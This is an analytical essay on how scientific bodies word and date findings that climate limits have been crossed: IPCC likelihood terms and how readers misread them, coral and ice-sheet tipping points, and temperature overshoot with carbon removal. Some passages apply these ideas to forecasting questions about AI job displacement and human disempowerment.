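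The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both. Confidence is a judgement about how well founded a finding is, so "high confidence" does not correspond to a percentage.

The authors choose a scale based on how much they know. If they can put a probability on an outcome, they use a likelihood word, and readers may assume that confidence is high unless told otherwise. If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they give a confidence level where they can. If a quantity is ambiguous or nobody can measure it, they describe the evidence and the agreement without using either scale. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as fact.

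### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

In 1990, the IPCC's first assessment found that the warming so far could still be natural variability. It did not expect anyone to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for at least another decade. The later assessments moved in steps:

| Year | Finding | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | none |
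| 2001 | Most of the warming of the last 50 years is "likely to have been due to the increase in greenhouse gas concentrations" | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Most of the warming since the mid-20th century is "very likely due to the observed increase in anthropogenic greenhouse gas concentrations" | above 90% |
| 2013 | It is "extremely likely that human influence has been the dominant cause" of the warming since the mid-20th century | 95–100% |
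| 2021 | It is "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | none (stated as fact) |

Evidence accumulated the whole time, and no discovery separates one row from the next. Each step's date is when the IPCC published. A reader could defend 1995, 2007 or 2021 as the date when scientists established that people are warming the planet, depending on the standard of proof.

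The claim also changed, from one about greenhouse gases alone in 2001 and 2007 to one about human influence as a whole in 2013. The 2021 sentence drops "most" and "dominant", so the strongest word in the table applies to a claim that is easier to establish than the 2013 claim. The IPCC estimated the size of the human share separately that year. It found that people had caused 1.07°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C, which is practically all of the warming observed.

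### What "unlikely" means for 1.5°C

Thorne and colleagues use the same scale to judge whether warming has crossed 1.5°C. They rate a crossing by the end of 2024 as "unlikely" for realised warming and "very unlikely" for human-induced warming alone.

The probabilities behind the first verdict are close to the 10% limit for "very unlikely". Just under 10% of the combinations of method and temperature history were above 1.5°C, while a bell curve fitted to the estimate of 1.40°C and its 95% range gives about 13%. Because the second figure is over the limit, the weaker "unlikely" is a reasonable choice. But a reader who sees only that word can't tell whether the probability is closer to 13% or 30%.

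The same bell curve shows how the verdict would change if realised warming continued at 0.27°C per decade and the uncertainty stayed the same:

| Wording for "realised warming has passed 1.5°C" | First justified |
|---|---|
| About as likely as not | spring 2027 |
| Likely | early 2030 |
| Very likely | late 2032 |
| Virtually certain | mid-2036 |

The declaration would therefore take about nine years, mostly because the nineteenth-century baseline is uncertain. If the parties to the treaty fixed the warming up to 1981–2010 at 0.7°C, as Thorne and colleagues did in one of their calculations, the same steps would run from late 2029 to early 2032. The IPCC can change its wording only when it publishes, and it opened the first draft of its next physical-science volume to expert review in August 2026.

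### How readers understand the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the probability words, some could look up the official table defining them, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each word.

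Without numbers in the sentence, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, and a quarter of the participants put it below 70%. The median for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely", although "very unlikely" is supposed to mean less than 10%. Access to the table helped only a little, raising the share of participants' ranges that fitted the official definitions from 6% to 14%. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better. It moved the median for "very likely" to 90% and for "very unlikely" to 17%, and reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

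The experiment probably exaggerates the trouble with the low end of the scale. To get enough sentences with "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the researchers reversed some that originally had "likely" or "very likely". Three of the six low-probability sentences therefore contained a double negative, such as a claim that cyclones are unlikely not to become more intense. Some participants may have lost track of which outcome they were rating.

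A much larger study in 2014 found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The average reading of "very unlikely" was 41% (Mother Jones, *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming*, 2014). Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers to the terms doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme ones.

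Even when people could see the numerical definitions, only about 40% gave answers that matched them, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu's explanation was that some people can't keep their own opinion of the climate out of their estimate of what the authors meant. If so, better wording can remove only part of the error.

Calling an outcome "unlikely" can also make people think that scientists disagree about it. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one of them, 481 people in the UK took "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" to mean roughly the same probability, about 20%. But 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for the other phrase.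 When asked to name an "unlikely" rise in sea level, 60% chose a value that no model in the graph they were shown had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

For a forecast of disaster, "a small possibility" may well be better. In a later experiment, "10–33%" alone also conveyed more agreement than "unlikely", so printing the number helps with this problem as well as with the misreadings. The verdict that a crossing is "unlikely" would be clearer as "unlikely (about 10–15%)".

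### Overlapping words, confused scales and cautious committees

The IPCC's range for "likely" extends to 100%, so anything that is very likely is also likely. A reader can't know whether the authors chose "likely" because the probability was 70% or because they were being careful. Budescu recommends separate ranges that follow ordinary usage, such as 60–85% for "likely". When he and his colleagues derived such ranges from Americans' answers and tested them on Australians' and Britons' answers, about 40% of interpretations fell within the ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

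The IPCC's 2001 report used separate ranges, with "likely" ending at 90%. Open-ended ranges let authors state a minimum probability without claiming to know the maximum. New cut-offs would also make it harder to compare findings across reports. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an explicit range, such as 90–95%, when authors have enough information to give one. Using that option more often would solve most of the problem without redefining any words.

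The difference between likelihood and confidence confuses even the people who write the reports. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors and found that they gave wider probability intervals for the same likelihood word when it came with "medium confidence" instead of "high confidence". About 80% of the physical scientists said they followed the IPCC's guidance on these terms always or very frequently, but only half of the engineers did. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* points out that the IPCC had not updated the guidance since 2010 despite complaints of this kind.

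Authors can often give a wide range with high confidence or a narrow one with less, for example "at least 66%, high confidence" and "80–90%, medium confidence" for the same event. One proposed fix is to report both. Critics advised the IPCC against this, and its proposers defend it in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025). Reporting both would describe the state of knowledge better, but readers who already struggle to interpret one phrase would have to interpret two.

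A third complaint is that consensus makes committees timid. Budescu and colleagues cite Michael Oppenheimer and others, who argued in 2007 that the IPCC should pay more attention to uncertainty in the models themselves. The best-known example is the IPCC's projection that year of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea level rise by the end of the century. It left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the authors could not agree on how to model it. Governments also push for caution, since their delegates approve the summaries line by line. At the 1995 meeting in Madrid, "discernible" replaced the stronger "appreciable" after oil-exporting states objected.

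Mastrandrea and colleagues also worry about the opposite error, because a group that converges on a view tends to become too sure of it. They suggest each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts, and ask for information on unlikely but severe outcomes. These are sensible precautions against both errors, but they do not bind the government delegates who approve the text afterwards.

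### Whether an AI question could resolve on an official word

An official body's likelihood word can settle a forecasting question only if the body uses a fixed scale, assesses the exact claim in the question and has little reason to slant its answer. AI assessors do not even use a fixed scale when they describe the main uncertainties.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, is the closest counterpart on AI risk to an IPCC volume. Its summary calls it "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and gives no probability for any of these. A forecasting question can't be resolved using "plausible", because the word fits all three outcomes. The report notes that experts disagree about how large the effects on labour markets will be, according to Computer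 Weekly, and that their views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is similarly cautious. In its preliminary report, it affirms "broad, but not unilateral" agreement among its members. On jobs, it reports both a relative decline in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring. The economic forecasts it cites range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output grows tenfold and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In one large survey of experts, most of the disagreement remained even when they considered the same scenario for AI progress.

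The IPCC's rules call for describing the evidence without a likelihood word when evidence is limited and agreement is low. So the vagueness about job displacement as a whole is mostly justified. A likelihood word could be justified now for a narrower claim, such as that employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen relative to other occupations.

Suppose a question writer asks whether the UN panel will, by the end of 2028, call it at least "likely" that AI has cut clerical employment in a given country by 10%. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, so the timing could work. But the writer would have to say how to judge the question if the panel uses other words or doesn't mention clerks. The same problem could easily have arisen with climate. In 2013, someone might have asked whether the next IPCC assessment would call it "virtually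 certain" that people had caused most of the recent warming. The 2021 summary instead used "unequivocal", and for a different claim, so a judge would have had to decide whether that counted.

Shading is the harder problem. Once money or a legal duty depends on a word, the assessors know what each choice will trigger, and near a boundary they could change the word by bending the evidence only slightly. For 1.5°C, two methods applied in good faith give 9.6% and 13%, and that difference is enough to change the word.

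The best protection is to resolve the question using probabilities that the assessors commit to early. Each member would privately record a probability before the group meets, and the body would publish all of them, with reasons, alongside the agreed text. The question would then resolve to the median of those probabilities, so shifting the median by three points would change the result by three points rather than flip it from no to yes. Members should not be allowed to bet on the outcome. For claims that later data settle, outsiders could check whether those the body called "likely" proved true at least two-thirds of the time.

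None of this would correct a bias that all the members share, and forecasters would still be predicting experts' judgments rather than the labour market. An official probability is therefore worth using only for the causal part of a displacement question, which employment data alone can't settle. It is premature for disempowerment, because the IPCC's guidance would rule out even a confidence level as long as nobody can say how to measure people's influence.

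## Declaring tipping points crossed, from coral reefs to ice sheets

A tipping point is a level beyond which a change in a system feeds itself and is hard to reverse. It is a property of the system, unlike the 1.5°C limit, which governments chose and at which no one expects the climate to change abruptly at exactly that value. Saying that a system has crossed its tipping point can mean that it has passed a threshold value, that the change is under way, or that nobody can stop the change any more. These claims need different evidence, and the third is about the future.

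### A model with two stable states

Greenland's ice sheet is up to three kilometres thick, so much of its surface lies in cold, high air. When the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. A thin ice sheet may therefore keep shrinking in a climate where a thick one would survive. A very simple model has the same property:

rate of change of x = x − x³ − F

Here x is the state of the ice sheet (near 1 when it is large, near −1 when it is mostly gone) and F is the push from outside, such as warming, both in arbitrary units. When F is 0, the ice sheet can stay at either 1 or −1. As F rises, the large ice sheet shrinks only a little at first, with x falling to 0.79 when F is 0.3. At F = 0.385, x is still 0.58, but just beyond that value of F the large state no longer exists, and x falls to about −1.15.

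Lowering F back to 0.385 doesn't restore the ice, because the small ice sheet is also stable at that value. The ice sheet grows back only once F falls below −0.385.

The fall can also be very slow. Suppose the large ice sheet normally regains about two-thirds of a small loss in ten years. If F stays 10% above the threshold, x takes about 200 years to fall from 1 to 0. If F stays only 1% above it, the fall takes about 700 years, and for most of that time the ice sheet hardly seems to change. It is committed to collapse as long as F stays where it is, but it recovers if F drops to 0.3 while x is still above 0.34.

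### Early warnings and false alarms

Near the threshold, the forces that return the system to its stable state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from random disturbances. One year's departure then carries over into the next, and departures accumulate. If τ is the recovery time in years, ρ the correlation between one year and the next, and s² the variance of the yearly shocks, then:

ρ = e^(−1/τ)

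variance = s²/(1 − ρ²)

When the recovery time lengthens from two to ten years, ρ rises from 0.61 to 0.90 and the variance grows by a factor of 3.5. Researchers look for both signs in records of ice, forests and ocean currents.

Better measurement can raise the measured autocorrelation even when the system has not changed. Suppose the true autocorrelation, ρ, is 0.6, but the random error in early readings has as much variance as the signal. The measured autocorrelation is then only 0.30. If better instruments cut the variance of the error by nine-tenths, it rises to 0.55. The measured variance falls in this case, so requiring both autocorrelation and variance to rise would prevent the false alarm. This check fails if the shocks to the system become larger and longer-lasting, because both measures then rise without any loss of stability.

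Short records are another problem. In a comparison of two 20-year stretches of yearly data, the rise in ρ when the recovery time goes from two to five years is about as large as its standard error. Tipping can also come without a warning, when one big shock tips the system or the push grows faster than the system can respond. Even a genuine warning doesn't give a date, because that depends on where the threshold is and how fast the push will grow.

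### The coral declaration of October 2025

Overheated corals expel the algae that feed them and turn white, which is called bleaching. If the water stays hot, they starve. The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, with contributions from 160 scientists in 23 countries, announced that warm-water reefs were passing their tipping point. Perry (2025), in *World's coral reefs crossing survival limit*, calls this the first time scientists had declared a tipping point likely reached. Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, who led the report, said the scientists were "almost certain" of the crossing.

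Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, a summary of the evidence, puts the threshold for coral reefs at 1.2°C of global warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. It also estimates a more than 99% chance that reefs will tip even if warming stabilises at 1.5°C. The 99% follows from treating 1.5°C as the top of the range, so it is not separate evidence.

Thorne and colleagues estimate that long-term warming passed 1.0°C in 2010, which puts the 1.2°C crossing at about 2017. Forster and colleagues expect human-induced warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. The threshold's range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C therefore allows a crossing date anywhere from 2010 to about 2030.

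Warming had already passed the central estimate when the same project published its first report in 2023. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, explain why the declaration came only in 2025. A single year had exceeded 1.5°C, they had become more certain that long-term warming would also exceed it within a decade, and the worst bleaching event on record had exposed more than 80% of the world's reefs to bleaching-level heat. A forecast and new evidence of damage therefore prompted the declaration. A single hot year matters more for reefs than for the Paris limit, because it can kill corals.

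The figure of 1.2°C is itself partly a judgement. *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points* (Pearce-Kelly, Altieri and colleagues, 2025) supports it with earlier assessments of how reefs respond to warming. For example, large-scale bleaching became apparent at around 0.7°C, and the IPCC expected a very high risk at 1.2°C and the loss of 70 to 90% of corals at 1.5°C. During peer review, one reviewer questioned the paper's subjectivity and its lack of a systematic review, which the editor considered acceptable in a perspective piece. A *Referee Report* (2024) asked for more explanation of the choice of 1.2°C.

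### The dispute over whether reefs can recover

Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland agreed that reefs were declining but cited emerging evidence that some could remain viable at 2°C, according to e-mc2.gr's *Planet’s first catastrophic climate tipping point reached, report says*. He also worried that people would give up on reefs if they thought reefs were beyond saving.

Vogt-Vincent (2026), in *Expert Comment*, objects that many projections measure heat stress as if corals can't adapt. Researchers multiply a heatwave's excess over a fixed local threshold by its length in weeks, so four weeks at 29°C, where the threshold is 28°C, count as four "degree heating weeks". If corals' tolerance rose by half a degree, the same heatwave would count as only two. With the fixed threshold, climate models project at least eight degree heating weeks almost every year by the end of the century,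 even with 2°C of global warming, which would leave corals little time to recover. Vogt-Vincent notes that corals now survive heat that killed many of them 50 years ago. In models that include evolution, reefs could begin to recover after 2050 if warming stays within 2°C, though the outlook is worse in the Atlantic.

*Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable* (Vogt-Vincent, McManus and Toonen, 2026) concludes that the status of coral tipping points is uncertain and that overstating confidence damages trust in scientists.

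The best measurements come from the Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network (GCRMN), which in August 2026 published results from more than 36,000 sites. Its *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026) reports that living hard coral covered an average of 30.2% of reef surfaces in 1980–2009 and about 25.8% in 2024. Cover declined over the long term in four of ten regions, showed no net change in four and increased in two. Seaweed, which can take over dead reefs and keep young corals from settling, increased by about 45% in four decades. But it still covered only 6.8% of reef surfaces, and GCRMN sees no sign in this of irreversible change at the global scale. Coral cover was already low in the 1980–2009 baseline period, since Vogt-Vincent estimates that overfishing, pollution and disease had halved it by the late 20th century.

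Pearce-Kelly and colleagues count a reef as collapsed when coral cover is below about 10% and has failed to recover for a decade. The global average is far above that level, though some individual reefs may be below it. The average would take about two centuries to fall to 10% if every future bleaching event removed 8% of the coral and reefs regained 6% before the next event, five or six years later. These rates are close to recent ones. The four global bleaching events since 1998 each removed 6.5 to 9.9% of the coral, and cover grew by about 6% between 2017 and 2019.

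Reefs would therefore collapse much faster only if heatwaves got worse or closer together, which may already be happening. According to GCRMN's *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026), the 2026 El Niño probably left many of the reefs hit in 2024 with little more than a year to begin recovering.

Melanie McField helped write the coral chapter behind the declaration and Mumby criticised the declaration, yet both co-authored the monitoring report edited by González-Rivero, Dallison and colleagues (2026). Researchers can apparently agree on how much coral is left and still disagree about whether it is bound to be lost.

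McField and colleagues wrote that the loss of coral reefs was "a process" and that avoiding irreversible damage depended on how far and for how long warming exceeds the threshold. News reports nevertheless described a "point of no return", which turned a claim that reefs had passed a temperature threshold and were dying into a claim that nobody could save them.

### Ice sheets that respond over centuries

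The West Antarctic ice sheet rests largely on ground below sea level, and in many places the ground slopes downward inland. Warm seawater melts the ice where it begins to float. As that boundary retreats onto deeper ground, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and causes further retreat.

Scientists do not know exactly when this process starts to sustain itself. Space Daily's *Scientists say the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could collapse* (2026) describes a modelling study that puts the threshold for an irreversible collapse between zero and 0.25°C of ocean warming above the present level. Estimates for Greenland range from below 1°C to about 3°C of global warming, so the world may have passed that threshold already or may not reach it this century.

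In October 2025, Lenton said that parts of both ice sheets looked "perilously close" to tipping. In November 2026, Xinhua reported on a study in which researchers at Exeter and the British Antarctic Survey said both ice sheets may already have passed their tipping points, singling out parts of West Antarctica, including the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers. Complete loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet would raise sea level by about five metres, and complete loss of Greenland's would raise it by about seven, in both cases over centuries to millennia. "May" has no stated probability here, so the change from "close" to "may have passed" is hard to score as a forecast.

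The strongest case that future ice loss is already committed comes from new work on Thwaites Glacier. A model by UC Irvine (2026) and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory allows warm seawater to reach a larger area beneath the ice. It projects that Thwaites will add up to 30 millimetres to sea level by 2100 even without further warming, twice the earlier estimates. The melting would continue for another 150 years even if the seawater cooled, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026).

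Thirty millimetres is 0.6% of the five metres that the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet could add to sea level. If the ice sheet is already committed to collapse, people measuring sea level in 2100 will have seen almost none of the rise from this glacier's region. Evidence that collapse is already committed therefore has to come from models of the ice and the ground beneath it, and observations can only test whether those models reproduce the retreat so far.

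| Claim | Warm-water coral reefs | West Antarctic ice sheet |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold has been passed | Central estimate passed in about 2017, upper estimate not yet | Possibly |
| The change is under way | Yes, coral cover is about 15% below its 1980–2009 average | Yes, Thwaites is losing ice |
| Nobody can stop it | Disputed, and conditional on future warming | Models suggest that Thwaites will keep melting for a long time; less certain for the whole ice sheet |

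### Whether the label helps

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the term combines abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification, which need not occur together. Ice-sheet loss is irreversible and self-amplifying but not abrupt on a human timescale. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice, the first tipping point climate scientists proposed, seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying.

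The word "point" also implies a definite threshold, which may not exist. A review that Kopp and colleagues cite puts the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards, between 1.4 and 8.0°C of warming. In at least some models, the circulation collapses in some runs but not in others with the same greenhouse gas levels. More research can't narrow the range to one temperature if chance also affects whether the circulation collapses.

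They also fear that people will mistake policy targets for physical thresholds. Surveys and interviews from 2017 suggest that this confusion was common among participants in the international climate negotiations. If the world passes 1.5°C without a visible catastrophe, scientists may lose credibility even though they never predicted one at that temperature.

Scientists who use the term "tipping point" say it draws attention to dangers that a smooth curve would hide. Lenton also applies it to helpful changes such as the spread of electric cars, and told Perry that this "gives us agency back". McField and colleagues respond to the worry that people will give up by saying that passing the threshold makes local conservation more urgent. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), Pep Canadell of the Global Carbon Project sets aside the argument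 over definitions because the harms are growing either way.

There is little evidence on how the label "tipping point" affects the public. In one experiment that Kopp and colleagues describe, people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. That supports neither the hope that the label motivates people nor the fear that it paralyses them. The advice to name each trait separately is still clearly right for anyone who has to date a crossing, because they can check whether a change was abrupt long before anyone knows whether it was irreversible.

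### Whether anyone could show that disempowerment is irreversible

Calling disempowerment irreversible means claiming that nobody can stop or undo it. That would require a self-reinforcing loop, such as the one Kulveit and colleagues propose. As the economy and the state depend less on people's work, people have less leverage to demand limits on AI, so AI takes over more of the work.

A feedback loop does not always create a tipping point. If people lose ten points on some scale of influence, and every loss causes a further loss half as large, the losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. If every loss instead causes another of at least the same size, the decline continues until something outside the loop stops it. Glaciologists can estimate the strength of such a feedback from the physics of ice. Nobody has measured that strength for political influence, where elections, courts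 and strikes counteract losses.

Elections provide too little data for early-warning statistics, since a country that votes every four years produces only five national results in 20 years. We could learn more from a deliberate disturbance. For example, a benefits office could switch off its AI system for one week a year and record how long its staff take to restore normal service. If that time grew from two days to two months, the office would be losing its ability to manage without AI. But this test would measure dependence in one office, not whether voters could still force a change of policy. Kopp and colleagues argue that people can judge irreversibility in social systems only in retrospect. A society can also respond to the warning, unlike an ice sheet.

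Commitment is easier to see in job displacement. Imagine an occupation in which people work for 40 years, with equal numbers at every stage, and employers stop training newcomers. It loses 2.5% of its original workforce each year, so 90% remain after four years, but the occupation will eventually disappear if training does not resume. This is visible in the number of trainees long before it is visible in total employment. Employers can still resume training, at least while enough experienced workers remain to teach newcomers.

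A question about a level can be resolved once somebody publishes a number. A question about commitment is harder to resolve because the answer depends on what would happen if people tried to reverse the change, and the deadline may pass without anyone trying. For example, how much influence people have in 2040 doesn't settle whether its loss was already unstoppable in 2030. If they have little, they may have neglected chances to prevent the loss, and if they still have influence, the loss may have been unstoppable but slow.

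The definition of a collapsed reef suggests a more practical wording, because it combines a low level with a long failure to recover. An author could ask whether officials in a named agency will overturn fewer than 1% of an AI system's recommendations in every year for a decade, including at least three years after a law that orders closer human review. The question would take more than ten years to resolve. A yes would show that the loss had lasted a decade despite one serious attempt to reverse it, but would not prove that it was permanent.

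## Temporary overshoot and reversible outcomes

Global temperature could pass 1.5°C and fall back below it within decades, which climate scientists call an overshoot. A collapsed ice sheet would take far longer to regrow. An overshoot makes the crossing harder to judge, because the world may pass a limit around 2030 and be back below it in 2100.

### The IPCC's two classes and the way back

In its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC sorted scenarios into classes by the warming they lead to. Scenarios in two of these classes have a better than even chance of ending the century with warming below 1.5°C.

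| | C1, no or limited overshoot | C2, high overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding 1.5°C this century | 67% or less | above 67% |
| Size of the overshoot | up to about 0.1°C | 0.1–0.3°C |
| Duration | up to several decades | up to several decades |
| Median peak | 1.6°C | 1.7°C |
| Median in 2100 | 1.3°C | 1.4°C |

A scenario can therefore spend decades above 1.5°C and still belong to a 1.5°C class. According to *10 Years After the Paris Agreement* (Sundvor, 2026), scientists no longer consider C1 attainable, and the lowest peak in updated scenarios is about 1.7°C.

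Cutting emissions to zero would stop the warming but not reverse it. The carbon dioxide already in the air would still push temperature up as the planet adjusts to it, while the oceans and land would push temperature down by absorbing some of it. Sundvor explains that the two effects roughly cancel. To cool the planet, people have to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit, which is called net-negative emissions.

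The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by 0.45°C. If removal cools it at the same rate, then:

net removal in billion tonnes ≈ 2,200 × (peak warming − 1.5°C)

Reversing 0.1°C of warming takes the removal of about 220 billion tonnes of CO2. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* gives a similar figure, about five years of current global emissions. Returning from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would therefore take the removal of about 660 billion tonnes, or 13 billion tonnes a year for 50 years.

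People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That would have to rise to 8.75 billion by 2050 for a chance of meeting the 1.5°C target in 2100, according to Resilience's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* (2026). *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortfall in national pledges at 5.2 billion tonnes a year by 2050. Even at 8.75 billion tonnes a year, with no remaining emissions to offset, removing 0.1°C of warming would take 25 years. Deep cuts in methane emissions would help, because methane stays in the air for only about a decade.

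### From avoiding an overshoot to limiting it

In November 2025, WMO's *2025 set to be second or third warmest year on record* quoted the agency's head, Celeste Saulo, as saying it would be "virtually impossible" to avoid temporarily overshooting 1.5°C. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to make the overshoot "as small, as short, and as safe as possible". Later that month, at the COP30 climate conference, the parties to the Paris Agreement resolved to limit "both the magnitude and the duration of any temperature overshoot", as the COP Universities Alliance quotes the decision. Sundvor calls this their first formal acknowledgement that warming might temporarily exceed 1.5°C.

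In January 2026, Copernicus director Carlo Buontempo said of the 1.5°C limit, "We are bound to pass it", Insurance Journal reported. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published *Limiting Overshoot* on 2 September. This was the first time UNEP had described staying below 1.5°C as impossible rather than unlikely, according to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*.

Fortune (2026) reports that UNEP's most optimistic scenario peaks at 1.8°C around mid-century, while current policies lead to 2.6°C by 2100. UNEP treats 1.8°C as a practical ceiling because returning to 1.5°C this century would be much harder from any higher peak. It recommends rapid emission cuts followed by decades of net carbon removal, but calls this "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway". Even an optimistic expansion of removal would probably lower temperature by no more than a few tenths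 of a degree this century, according to a Russian translation of UNEP's key messages. Eos also quotes UNEP's warning that merely staying at net zero could fill the estimated storage capacity of sedimentary basins by 2200.

Debra Roberts, who co-wrote the report, told Carrier Management (2026) that countries' ambition will determine whether the overshoot "lasts for decades or lasts for millennia". Present pledges suggest a long overshoot. In October, UNEP called exceeding the limit "imminent and unavoidable" and estimated that keeping the overshoot as small as possible, with a peak of 1.7–1.8°C, requires cutting emissions by 45% by 2035. Countries' pledges would cut them by 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

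At COP31 in November, a draft of the main political decision expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C. The draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), repeated the aim of limiting the overshoot's size and duration and proposed a high-level dialogue on the science. The decision failed on 22 November for other reasons. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected a text without clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on such a reference. Neither the COP30 sentence nor its counterpart in the COP31 draft gives a figure for how large or how long an overshoot may be.

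These official statements are forecasts. Agencies called the crossing unavoidable while Thorne and colleagues still judged it unlikely to have happened. A question about when UNEP says an overshoot is unavoidable therefore resolves earlier than one about when warming passes 1.5°C.

### Why the return is uncertain

The overshoot sizes in the IPCC's classes are medians, so actual overshoot could be much larger. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) ran a scenario through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, all consistent with the IPCC's uncertainty ranges. The scenario reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2060 and, in the median case, warming peaks close to 1.5°C without any net removal of carbon dioxide. In a quarter of the versions, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 required more than 400 billion tonnes of net removal. Up to 200 billion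 tonnes might be needed just to offset warming that continues after emissions reach net zero.

They therefore recommend building the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes as insurance, although they doubt it can be relied on. Methods other than planting forests remove only about two million tonnes a year and would have to grow more than a thousandfold by 2050. The estimate of how much removal is needed is also uncertain, because simple models have little data on how the climate responds to net-negative emissions.

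Some losses would remain even if temperature returned on schedule. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that every century above 1.5°C adds about 40 cm to sea level by 2300, on top of about 80 cm without an overshoot. At that rate, a 70-year overshoot would add nearly 30 cm, although the relationship may not hold for scenarios unlike the ones they used. Regional climates can also lag behind the global average. In one of their two detailed models, the Atlantic circulation recovers about 100 years after peak warming, so northern Europe would not get its old climate back as soon as the world returned to 1.5°C.

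Cooling is still worth pursuing, because a decline of 0.03–0.04°C per decade would avoid about 40 cm of sea level rise by 2300, compared with staying at the peak temperature. But the benefit comes too late for most planners, who would need to look at least 50 years ahead before it affected their decisions. A town that builds a sea wall in 2035, for example, has to prepare for the peak temperature.

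### Whether a regained limit counts as kept

Schleussner and colleagues read 1.5°C as a long-term upper limit, so reversing any overshoot is part of meeting the Paris goal. Carbon Brief reports that UNEP also considers its lowest-overshoot scenario "aligned" with that goal. On a stricter reading, warming that reaches 1.8°C has not been limited to 1.5°C, even if temperatures later fall. The treaty's wording allows both readings, but it is more accurate to describe the limit as "exceeded and later regained" than as "kept", especially for people whose islands flood during the overshoot.

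The lenient reading also postpones judgement until 2100, when none of today's governments will be in office. *Temperature overshoot responses to ambitious forestation in an Earth System Model* warns that treating overshoot as normal could give politicians room for inaction. *Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions* notes that people increasingly discuss overshoot as a way to delay the costly move away from carbon. Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics thinks UNEP's report could become a "call to apathy". Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) objects that the report mentions a fossil fuel phase-out only once, in passing, and maintains that the most ambitious emissions cuts could still bring warming well below 1.5°C by the end of the century.

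According to Newcastle University's *Limiting Overshoot* (2026), UNEP says carbon dioxide removal must come in addition to emission cuts. Emission cuts still matter because five more years at current emissions would add roughly 0.1°C to peak warming and another 220 billion tonnes to the amount that must be removed. Geden and Reisinger (2025) point out in *Overshoot* that returning to 1.5°C would carry less risk than staying above it permanently, which is a reason to plan for the return even after warming passes the limit.

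The worry that the overshoot category causes delay is reasonable but hard to confirm, because governments were cutting emissions too slowly long before they started talking about overshoot. Interim tests seem a better response than abandoning the category. Long before 2100, researchers can check whether emissions fall by 45% by 2035 and whether warming peaks below 1.8°C.

### Confirming both crossings

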